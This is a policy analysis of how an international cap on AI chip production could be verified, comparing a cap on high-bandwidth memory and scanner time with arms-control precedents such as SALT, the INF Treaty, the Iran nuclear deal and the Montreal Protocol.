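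Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data center that gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 750 H100s). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can also apply to chips already in place if a data center later starts to serve such customers. To enforce this, BIS has to know where chips are and who uses them, possibly for years, which isn't necessary for a production count.

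A cap would face the same difficulty if it gave each country a share of the accelerators. For instance, the United States and China might agree on 20 gigawatts a year for the world and 5 for China. The factories' figures could confirm the world total but not China's share, because chips would cross borders afterward and Chinese companies could rent more abroad. If each party's limit applied to its own production, inspectors could check it at the factories. China, which makes far fewer accelerators, would then want a larger production limit or a guaranteed right to buy them from others.

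A factory that hid chips from the count would still need to sell them, and it could use dealers who already smuggle accelerators. Their buyers can't purchase openly, so they would ask few questions. Customs officers who seize smuggled accelerators should therefore report the serial numbers to the treaty's inspectors. Most of the numbers will match the factory's records, suggesting that a customer resold the chips dishonestly. If a chip has no matching record, inspectors should investigate the factory that made it.

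## Capping high-bandwidth memory instead

To enforce a cap on AI accelerators, inspectors must decide which chips count as accelerators, and chip designers have good reason to make that difficult. A cap on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) mostly avoids this problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies. A cap on HBM would therefore affect AI almost entirely, with little effect on other uses of advanced chips.

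### How a wafer becomes HBM

A fab prints the DRAM dies for HBM with the same scanners it uses for PC memory, but with different masks. It then etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These through-silicon vias carry signals between the stacked dies. The manufacturer grinds the wafer down to about 50 micrometres, half the thickness of a sheet of paper, cuts out the dies and bonds them into stacks, usually of 8 or 12. Each stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that passes data between the stack and the accelerator.

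The vias are the first sign of HBM that an inspector could see without examining the masks. They aren't quite proof, because some large server memory modules also contain them. Once the dies are on a base die, they are almost certainly HBM.

### Stacks, gigabytes or bandwidth

American export rules identify advanced HBM by its memory bandwidth density, the data a stack can move per second divided by the stack's area. The threshold is 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. HBM2, which dates from 2016, falls below the threshold, and all later generations exceed it. Graphics memory has a density below 1, so a treaty could lower the threshold to include HBM2 without affecting gaming cards.

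The parties would also have to choose a unit for the cap. This table shows how much arithmetic three accelerators get out of their memory, in petaflops (thousands of trillions of operations a second) at 4-bit precision:

| Accelerator | Stacks | Gigabytes | Terabytes per second | Petaflops | Petaflops per stack | Petaflops per 100 gigabytes | Petaflops per terabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
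| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 288 | 8 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra, 2028 estimate | 8 | 256 | 31 | 38 | 4.8 | 14.8 | 1.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 4 | 144 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

(The ratios are arithmetic. The other figures come from Epoch AI, except for the B300's memory capacity, which is Nvidia's.)

If a treaty capped the number of stacks, Nvidia could get nearly three times as much arithmetic from each stack in 2028 as it does with the B300. A cap in gigabytes would limit arithmetic slightly less, because designers can give each chip less memory. TrendForce (2026) describes this trade-off within a single generation of HBM, where fewer layers per stack mean less memory per chip but more chips. With an allowance of a billion gigabytes, Nvidia could sell 3.5 million chips with 288 gigabytes each, or 5.2 million with 192. It is already considering configurations as small as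 192 gigabytes for Rubin Ultra, because HBM is scarce.

Under a cap on total bandwidth, the arithmetic per unit of bandwidth would fall by about a quarter between the B300 and Rubin Ultra. That forecast is uncertain, since Epoch AI thinks Rubin Ultra's bandwidth could be anywhere from 22 to 41 terabytes a second, and at 22 the ratio would hardly change. On current plans, bandwidth still looks like the tightest of the three units.

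Bandwidth is also the hardest to inspect. An X-ray can show how many layers a stack has, but not its speed, which depends on how the maker and the customer run it. The treaty could give each model of stack a fixed rating, based on the highest speed at which any customer uses it. Inspectors would then only have to count the stacks of each model and multiply by its rating. One loophole would remain, because taller stacks can hold more data at the same bandwidth. Huawei lists the 950DT with either 96 or 144 gigabytes, both at 4 terabytes a second.

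### Checking the count by double entry

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would declare every stack they shipped, with its serial number. TSMC and the other companies that package accelerators would declare every stack they received, so neither side could hide a shipment without the other's help. If the makers declared 10 million stacks for a quarter, the packagers declared 9.5 million, and inspectors found 400,000 in transit or in warehouses, 100,000 would be missing, enough for 12,500 accelerators like the B300.

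Outsiders can already do a crude version of this check. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* compares the estimated supply of HBM with the amount the four big designers' chips must have used. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38 percent of the supply was unaccounted for. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement.

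Epoch AI warns that the unexplained share also includes buyers it doesn't track and errors in its model, and that its annual figures are more reliable than its quarterly ones. Public data can reveal the diversion of a third of the world's supply, but inspectors would need the companies' own records to notice a loss of 2 or 3 percent. They would also have to allow for delays, since packagers use HBM at least eight weeks before the finished accelerator ships.

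Memory can also be diverted even when the two sets of records agree. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that buyers in China could remove the stacks and reuse them. AI Frontiers describes this as a way around the controls, which covered loose stacks but not HBM already built into a chip. Samsung's deliveries and the packagers' receipts could still have matched. The packagers should therefore also record which chip each stack went into, and inspectors should examine some of those chips.

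Samsung poses a different problem, because it both makes HBM and packages chips. It could leave the same stacks out of both declarations.

### Inside the memory factory

Inspectors would still need to watch some production, since double entry can't reveal stacks that both maker and buyer leave out of their records. They could count wafers entering the via-etching step and finished stacks leaving the test line, then reconcile the two counts with a material balance.

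The scrap needs particular attention because a small failure rate per layer compounds as the stack grows. If each of 12 layers bonds correctly 99 percent of the time, 89 percent of the stacks work. A maker that falsely claimed a rate of 98.5 percent per layer would report that only 83 percent work, and could hide about one good stack in 17 as scrap.

The base dies offer another check, because each stack needs exactly one. SK Hynix gets the base dies for HBM4, the newest generation, from TSMC, so TSMC's deliveries would limit how many HBM4 stacks SK Hynix could make. Micron makes its own base dies, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), so inspectors would learn less from them.

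None of this requires inspectors to see how a fab prints its memory cells, which is among its most valuable trade secrets. Some of the work also takes place outside the fab. For example, Micron expects a new HBM packaging plant in Singapore to add to its supply in 2027. But a memory fab could secretly send wafers to another company for the later steps. Patel and colleagues report that the Chinese packaging firms JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to make vias and stack dies. Inspectors would have to visit such firms too, and could look for the machines that do this work.

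### Does HBM limit AI output?

HBM is the most expensive part of a typical accelerator. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the HBM in that chip at about $2,900. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 percent of the four big designers' spending on components in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. A high price suggests scarcity but doesn't prove that more HBM would mean more accelerators. The same designers used over 90 percent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in 2025, so packaging may have limited their output just as much.

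Huawei is a better test, because it has access to many logic dies but little HBM. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese companies had acquired 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for another 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million that year if HBM were no obstacle. They also noted that Chinese negotiators had asked the US to relax its controls on HBM but had not asked for more lithography tools or access to TSMC. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind this estimate, wants tighter controls, but the Chinese request supports its view of the shortage.

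The firm probably underestimated Huawei's total output. It expected fewer than a million Ascends in 2026, while Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million, in line with a Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's plans. About 750,000 of these are Ascend 950PRs, which contain no HBM. Another 430,000 depend on HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier years, and 80,000 on newly smuggled stacks. Only about 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The shortage greatly restricted Huawei's production of accelerators with HBM, but the company made up for part of it with the 950PR.

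### More memory for phones and PCs

A cap on scanners could take chipmaking capacity away from phones and PCs long before it limited AI. Capping high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would instead leave more capacity for those products, because memory makers could use the wafers freed from HBM to make ordinary memory.

HBM needs much more wafer per gigabyte than PC memory, partly because the vias and the wide data connection take up area, and partly because one bad layer can ruin a stack. Micron says HBM uses three times as much wafer per gigabyte as DDR5, the current standard for PCs, and that this ratio rises with each generation of HBM. TrendForce estimates that by the end of 2026, HBM will take 22 percent of DRAM wafers but provide only 9 percent of the gigabytes, which implies a ratio of about 2.9 relative to other DRAM.

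TrendForce (2025), citing Taiwan's Commercial Times, puts the world's DRAM capacity in 2026 at 40 exabytes, or 40 billion gigabytes. Suppose a treaty had cut HBM production in half that year and memory makers had used all the freed wafers for ordinary memory:

| | No cap | HBM halved |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wafers for HBM | 22% | 11% |
| Share of wafers for ordinary memory | 78% | 89% |
| HBM, exabytes | 3.6 | 1.8 |
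| Ordinary memory, exabytes | 36.4 | 41.5 |

Halving HBM production would have raised the supply of ordinary memory by 14 percent. The extra 5.1 billion gigabytes would have been enough for about 430 million phones with 12 gigabytes each, or nearly 70 phones for every B300 that Nvidia didn't build. TrendForce expects HBM to take 30 percent of wafers by the end of 2027, and halving it then would raise the supply of ordinary memory by 21 percent.

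Memory makers might not use all the freed capacity, because ordinary memory is less profitable than HBM and making much more of it would lower its price. They might also build fewer fabs. Micron said in December 2025 that it was raising its investment budget by $2 billion, mainly to produce more HBM and more memory on its newest process. Phone and PC makers would probably gain a lot in the first year or two of a cap, since the fabs already exist, but they might gain much less later.

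AI companies could also take back some of the ordinary memory by using it in accelerators. Each Ascend 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory, as much as ten or eleven phones with 12 gigabytes each, and it is apparently similar to the low-power kind used in phones. Using graphics memory instead would leave even less for everyone else, because a gigabyte of the latest type takes 1.7 times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard memory.

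### Accelerators without HBM

How much a designer loses by avoiding HBM depends on the work the chip does. A language model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt. The chip can handle many words at once, so it does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer piece by piece. For each piece, the chip has to read the model's parameters and the data it has stored about the conversation so far, and it often waits for memory.

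Huawei's two Ascend 950 models show the difference because they use the same logic dies. Both are rated at 2 petaflops, but the 950DT's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second and the 950PR's only 1.6. When memory bandwidth is the limit, the 950PR could decode at no more than 40 percent of the 950DT's speed. It should lose much less speed in prefill, which is what Huawei sells it for. TrendForce cites a Reuters report that the 950PR's price rose by about 30 percent during 2026, to more than 80,000 yuan. This suggests that buyers want it, though higher memory prices may explain part of the increase.

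Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which uses graphics memory, has similar ratings to the 950PR. Five of these cards would match the memory bandwidth of one B300, and about seven would match its arithmetic. The cards would also exchange data over slower links, a serious handicap when thousands of chips train one model together.

Training a model on existing text resembles prefill, so slower memory alone would not rule out using these chips for it. But developers now also train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, which involves a lot of decoding. Patel and colleagues therefore considered graphics and low-power memory unsuitable for training leading models this way or serving them to many users. Huawei's later decision to build half its accelerators without HBM suggests that such chips are still useful.

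Other designers keep the data on the logic chip itself. This memory is extremely fast, which makes it excellent for decoding, but it takes up a lot of silicon. The American company Cerebras makes a processor from an entire wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs 500 gigabytes, or 12 of these wafers. Two B300s could hold the same model, and their four logic dies take up about a fifteenth of a wafer. The 12 wafers would generate answers much faster, but replacing most of a company's HBM this way would take an enormous number of logic wafers. For training, Cerebras stores the parameters in ordinary memory outside the processor and streams them in, so it needs fewer wafers.

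The greatest leakage might come from combining HBM accelerators with chips that use cheaper memory. AI companies could reserve the HBM accelerators for decoding and do prefill on the other chips. If prefill had been taking up half of the HBM accelerators' time, the same amount of HBM could then support twice as much decoding. A strict HBM cap would therefore slow AI less than we would expect from the figures for HBM alone, and inspectors would also need to track accelerators without HBM.

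### Chinese HBM

China's own HBM is the other major leak, but accounts of its progress conflict. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) placed CXMT and a smaller rival, JHICC, at an early stage of testing in January. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites a Korean report that CXMT was unlikely to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026. But TrendForce relays a report that CXMT has begun making small amounts of HBM3E, the next version, and plans a large expansion in 2027. If the Korean report is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 Ascends with Chinese HBM is too high. AI Frontiers expected enough Chinese HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 accelerators, which now looks very optimistic.

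China produces little HBM compared with the leading manufacturers. Epoch AI assumes in its model that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Samsung and SK Hynix can already process 150,000 to 200,000 a month each, according to industry estimates cited by TrendForce (2026). Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM in 2028 to be equivalent to about a million H100s, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

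But if a cap that excluded China held Nvidia to a tenth of its expected output, Huawei's output would equal 10 percent of Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, more than Nvidia's capped output. An HBM cap would therefore need China's participation before the end of the decade, and inspectors would need access to CXMT. Double entry would be less convincing in China, because the memory makers and the packagers would answer to the same government.

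A cap on HBM would also need a rule for existing stockpiles. Loose stacks keep for years, and the rush to ship Samsung's HBM in December 2024 shows that companies can stockpile them on a month's notice. The parties could count every loose stack at the start, including any shipped after negotiations became public, and subtract it from its owner's first allowance.

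## How earlier treaties chose what to count

Negotiators of earlier treaties often couldn't count the thing they most wanted to limit, so they counted something close to it. Five agreements show what can happen next:

| Agreement | What the parties wanted to limit | What they counted | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | The power to strike with nuclear missiles | Missile launchers | Silos and submarines, by satellite |
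| SALT II (1979) | The same, plus bombers | Launchers and bombers, by type | Visible differences between types, by satellite |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Medium-range missiles on land | Missiles, stages and launchers | Bases, and shipments from one plant on each side |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran's ability to make a bomb quickly | Centrifuges and enriched uranium | Both, plus the making of centrifuge parts |
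| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Damage to the ozone layer | Production of harmful chemicals | Governments' own reports, and later the air |

### Launchers and warheads

In SALT I's Interim Agreement, signed in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers because satellites could photograph a silo under construction or a submarine in its shipyard, but could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The *Interim Agreement* (1972; Federation of American Scientists copy) barred both countries from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972. It allowed the United States up to 710 launchers on submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950.

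Each side checked the other's compliance only by satellite, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its own launchers. The agreement gives no total for land-based launchers, so each side had to rely on its own count of the other's.

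The agreement also let both sides modernize and replace their missiles, and it set no limit on warheads. The United States had been testing missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, since 1968. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) cites a White House letter of June 1972 that listed 5,900 warheads on the 1,710 missiles allowed to the United States and 3,700 on the Soviet Union's roughly 2,350 missiles. By these figures, the United States had 27 percent fewer missiles but 59 percent more warheads.

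Seven years later the United States declared exactly 1,710 launchers, but 1,046 of them were for missiles with multiple warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1979). The Soviet Union began deploying such missiles in 1974 and, Kieninger writes, added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Both countries could add warheads without breaking the agreement.

The negotiators were aware of this. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, warned that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". State Department officials wanted to ban multiple warheads, but the White House and the Pentagon opposed them. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger expected the technology to restore an American lead, but they misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would catch up.

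In a chip agreement, the side that expected its machines or designs to improve fastest would have the same reason to leave improvements unlimited. The speed of EUV scanners is the obvious example of such an improvement. Negotiators should be suspicious if one side insists both on limiting only the number of machines or chips and on allowing unlimited upgrades.

SALT I also left out missiles on trucks and trains. The United States wanted to ban these mobile launchers because they were hard to verify, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), but it withdrew the proposal to get the agreement signed. It instead declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but this declaration did not bind the Soviet Union. Negotiators who can't agree about DUV scanners may be tempted to settle for a similar declaration.

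The START treaty of 1991 closed the gap on warheads by limiting them as well as launchers. Inspectors could look at up to ten missiles a year to check that none carried more warheads than the treaty attributed to it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Potter (1977) called it a myth that a ban on multiple warheads had been verifiable only before the United States finished testing and deploying them. Either way, the two countries had built thousands of extra warheads by the time these inspections began.

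Negotiators would have less time with chips than they had with missiles. A new missile needs flight tests, which the other side can usually track, and then years of deployment. Chip designers release a faster accelerator about every year, and they test it indoors. Chipmaking scanners are also kept inside buildings, so even a simple count, which satellites could do for SALT I, would need inspectors.

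### Bombers and tankers

SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with part of the warhead problem by setting rules for whole types of weapon. It limited each side to 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be launchers for multiple-warhead missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

If either side had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted toward the lower limit. The treaty also counted every launcher in two listed Soviet missile areas, whatever the launcher held. A party that made its weapons hard to tell apart therefore used up more of its allowance.

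The treaty limited warheads per missile to the largest number that the owner had tested on that type. This limit was sometimes higher than the number deployed. The United States had tested its Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three, and it promised to stay at three. Negotiators could rate scanners in the same way, by the highest speed that ASML has demonstrated for a model, unless the owner can show that a particular machine lacks the parts to reach that speed.

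The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev heavy bombers as tankers to refuel other planes. A tanker that could easily be turned back into a bomber had to count as one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the SALT II treaty (1979), a tanker was exempt only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that show it can't do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to give all 31 tankers such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

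Repainting a bomber would not have exempted it, because it could still drop bombs. Sealing the bomb bay would have been closer to what the parties had in mind. An exempt chip should likewise lack something physical that an accelerator needs, such as the connections for high-bandwidth memory or for fast links to other chips. A software setting that slows the chip down is closer to repainting, because it leaves the hardware unchanged.

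The parties did not apply this standard to the Tu-142, a submarine hunter derived from the Tu-95 bomber. They agreed that it was a different type of airplane in its current configuration, so it needed no such features to be exempt. Negotiators of a chip agreement would probably face similar requests to exempt favored products. Exempting a single known airplane may do little harm, but manufacturers could make millions of chips from an exempt design.

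For chips, "observable" would have to mean visible to an inspector with an X-ray machine. New designs would also make a system based on types harder to run. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and it treated a missile as new if, for example, its length or weight differed by more than 5 percent from earlier ones. A chip can become much faster without getting bigger, and one company may release several designs in a year. Someone would have to rate each design before production started.

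SALT II is better evidence about how to write rules than how to enforce them. The United States didn't ratify the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, although both countries said they would observe it. The United States gave up that commitment in 1986, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

### At the gates of missile plants

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by May 1991, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). The treaty also banned production, which was awkward to check at Votkinsk, a Soviet plant that had assembled the banned SS-20, because the plant was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed.

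The SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. One of the few clear differences was the second stage, which measured 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. These figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official American history.

Inspectors could not enter the plant. Instead, up to 30 Americans lived beside it from July 1988, watched the gate around the clock and patrolled the fence. The treaty's inspection protocol, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, set out what they could do:

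- The plant had one main gate and at most two other exits, which the inspectors monitored with sensors. Aircraft could not land inside the fence except in an emergency.
- The plant declared every shipment that was big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle, but had to let it go if it was too small or too light.
- If a large container supposedly held something other than a missile, the Soviet side had to prove it.
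- If the container held a permitted missile, inspectors could measure it and make an image of the contents. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and look inside.

If a plant shipped 100 canisters in a year and 20 of them held banned missiles, inspectors who opened eight at random that year would find at least one of the 20 about 84 percent of the time. If only one canister held a banned missile, they would miss it 92 percent of the time, which is why they also wanted an image of every canister.

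CargoScan, the American X-ray system, was not running until almost 21 months after the first inspectors arrived. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to it, partly over its safety procedures and the storage of its tapes. On March 9 they took three missiles out through the gate without letting the Americans scan them. The inspectors had one canister opened and checked the other two railcars by hand, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both sides then spent five days at the plant, and the system was running by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

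The episode shows why it helps to have several ways to check the same shipment. If the X-ray had been the only one, the Soviet refusal would have left the inspectors unable to check it. The episode also suggests that negotiators should settle the technical details of any camera, sensor or counter in a chip factory before the cap takes effect.

Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for a banned American missile until 1987. They had less to discover there than the Americans had at Votkinsk, but the arrangement put the same kind of burden on both countries. In a chip agreement, China may want inspectors at an American or Taiwanese plant for the same reason, even if they would learn more at another site.

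Gate checks worked well enough for START's negotiators to adopt them too. But inspectors could see only what passed through the gates they watched, and under the INF Treaty the checks ended after 13 years. The State Department concluded every year from 2014 to 2018 that Russia was violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia denied that the missile could fly as far as the Americans claimed. In February 2019 the United States announced that it would leave the treaty. *Russia Denies it Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* (2020), an opinion piece in The Moscow Times, proposed that the Russian military exhibit the missile to settle the matter.

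Votkinsk is the most encouraging of the five cases for a chipmaker with secrets inside its fab, and its method would suit a factory that makes only one class of chip. But chips are harder to check for than missiles because they are so small. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore every car and most trucks, because no banned missile would fit inside. One person can carry a pod of 25 wafers, which has room for 1,500 large accelerator dies. At a yield of 70 percent, that is enough for about a megawatt of AI chips. Inspectors at a fab would have to check people and small parcels too, and they would need X-rays or samples to tell one tray of packaged chips from another.

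The difference in ownership is less clear. The Magna plant belonged to a private company, Hercules, so American negotiators had already opened private property to foreign inspectors. But Hercules made the missile motors for the US government. TSMC works mostly for private customers that have trade secrets, and few of these customers have a government contract that could compensate them.

### Iran's centrifuges and uranium

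The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries limited both Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the enriched uranium they produced. Centrifuges spin uranium at high speed to raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. That isotope makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, 3 to 5 percent of the uranium in most reactor fuel and around 90 percent in a bomb.

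Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges before the 2015 nuclear deal. It agreed that for ten years it would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of them, all IR-1s, its oldest model. For 15 years it could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into the centrifuges.

Either limit alone would have been weak, because most of the work of making bomb-grade uranium is already done at 3.67 percent. A rough calculation, with the standard formula for enrichment work and 0.9 units of work a year for each IR-1, gives the running time needed to make 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium, about enough for one bomb:

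| | 300 kilograms in stock | A large stock |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 centrifuges | 10 months | 3.5 months |
| 19,000 centrifuges | 2.7 months | 1 month |

These times leave out the weeks Iran would have needed to rearrange the machines. The American government estimated that the total was a year or more under the deal, compared with two to three months before it. Limiting the machines alone would have left Iran 3.5 months from a bomb, and limiting the uranium alone would have left it closer.

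The deal also specified the centrifuge model, so Iran could not replace its IR-1s with newer machines that do several times as much work. SALT I had no such rule for missiles. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the manufacture of rotor tubes and bellows, two important centrifuge parts, under a commitment meant to last 20 years. To equip a secret plant, Iran would first have needed a secret source of these parts.

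A combined limit on scanners and AI chips could use this design, with ASML's mirrors and light sources in place of the rotor tubes. But stored uranium does no harm until it is made into a bomb, while an AI chip adds to a country's compute as soon as someone plugs it in. A cap on chips therefore has to take effect before the chips leave the factory.

A secret enrichment plant also leaves traces. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories can detect tiny particles of enriched uranium on them even if the owner cleaned the room long before. The deal could therefore give Iran up to 24 days before inspectors entered a disputed site. A packaging plant could clear out its accelerators much faster and leave no particles showing which chips it had handled, so inspectors of chip plants would need access within hours or days.

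The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA its camera recordings, and in June 2022 it removed many of the cameras. The agency later said it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges and parts Iran had made. It could still count the machines at declared sites, but it could not be sure that Iran had no others. A gap of several months in a register of scanners or chips could create the same uncertainty, and inspectors would have to repeat the baseline count before anyone could trust the register again.

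Iran also accepted inspections in exchange for sanctions relief, while the other parties accepted no new inspections of their own. The United States and China would both have to open their factories to inspectors. The Iranian state controlled the centrifuges and could switch them off, but private companies own most EUV scanners and would demand to know who pays for idle ones.

### The Montreal Protocol and the unreported CFC-11

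The Montreal Protocol is the closest of the five to a product cap on a commercial industry. It was meant to keep chlorine and bromine out of the ozone layer. The chemicals that carried them leaked from millions of refrigerators, spray cans and foam panels, which nobody could inspect. A small number of plants made these chemicals, so the parties limited production and trade rather than emissions.

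The Montreal Protocol weights each tonne of a chemical by how much it harms the ozone layer. A tonne of halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. A factory therefore gains nothing by switching to a smaller amount of a more harmful chemical. A limit on the total computing power of AI chips would similarly weight each chip by its computing power. However, each generation of chips would need a new rating, whereas the chemical ratings rarely need to change because a molecule of CFC-11 does the same harm every year.

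The protocol's definition of production excludes chemicals that factories destroy or use up entirely in making other chemicals. The parties also allowed some essential uses, such as asthma inhalers, and gave developing countries more time. These exemptions helped almost every country accept the limits, but they also kept some dangerous materials in legal circulation. For instance, factories may make carbon tetrachloride, a controlled chemical, as a raw material for other products, and a secret factory needs it to make CFC-11.

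Under the Montreal Protocol, governments report their own production, and no international inspectors visit factories. By 2010 all parties were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11 for almost every use. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, after 2012. Old foam was also leaking the gas, but they concluded that this could not easily explain the increase and that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

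A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. They used air measurements from the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, and models of how the wind had carried the gas. Emissions from the region were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000 tonnes. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from everywhere, so the source of the rest remained unclear.

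The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

Scientists detected this breach without inspecting factories or relying on declarations, because CFC-11 mixes into the air and lasts for decades. The first paper on it still came about six years after emissions began to rise. That delay was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades. If AI output doubled every year, it would grow 64-fold in six years.

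Accelerators don't provide even this late warning. A large data center gives off heat, but the heat doesn't show whether the chips inside came from a declared factory, and chips in a warehouse give off none. Inspectors therefore can't detect a wrong world total by taking measurements from outside. They would have to compare companies' records, which can all miss a supply chain that lies entirely within one country.

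DuPont and other chemical companies also developed replacements for CFCs and could profit from the switch, which made them much less hostile to the limits. Nvidia and TSMC have no substitute product that would satisfy AI companies without adding compute, so they would probably fight a cap harder and for longer than the chemical companies did.

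## Exempting other chips from a scanner cap

A scanner cap strict enough to hold AI to 20 gigawatts a year could idle 244 of the world's 314 EUV scanners, because AI buyers might take all the time on the remaining 70. The parties could instead apply the limit of 70 scanners only to AI and let the other 244 print chips for phones, PCs and everything else. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which outlines a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, argues that such rules should mostly leave non-AI computing alone. One advantage is that only the few states and companies that deal in data-center chips would need to participate actively. However, the exemption would require someone to check what each scanner was printing.

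### Counting all scanner time as AI

If inspectors had to prove that a scanner was printing AI chips before its time counted toward the cap, a fab could evade the cap by keeping poor records and refusing visits. The parties can avoid this by counting all scanner time as AI chip production unless the operator proves otherwise. The American foundry rule makes a similar presumption about advanced logic dies.

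Suppose a chipmaker has ten scanners, six printing phone processors and four printing accelerators. If it proves what the six are doing, only the other four count against the AI allowance; otherwise, all ten do. Inspectors don't have to investigate the six phone-chip scanners, because the chipmaker would use up more of the allowance by withholding proof than by providing it.

The rule also helps with the burden of proving negative claims, which Harack and colleagues list among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. An inspector could confirm that a fab printed no AI chips only by seeing everything it printed. But the operator knows what it printed, so it can account for each hour with a positive claim, such as that scanner 7 spent Tuesday morning on a certain phone processor. Any hour it doesn't account for counts as AI. A new kind of accelerator would also count from its first wafer,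 without negotiators having to update a definition first.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is harsher. It would halt AI chip production at any facility where inspectors can't track the chips, until the treaty's technical body declares the tracking acceptable. Under the presumption, a fab that turned inspectors away could keep making chips, but only as long as its allowance covered all its scanners. Koopmanschap and Barten include the treaty's halt in the set of controls they consider technically sufficient.

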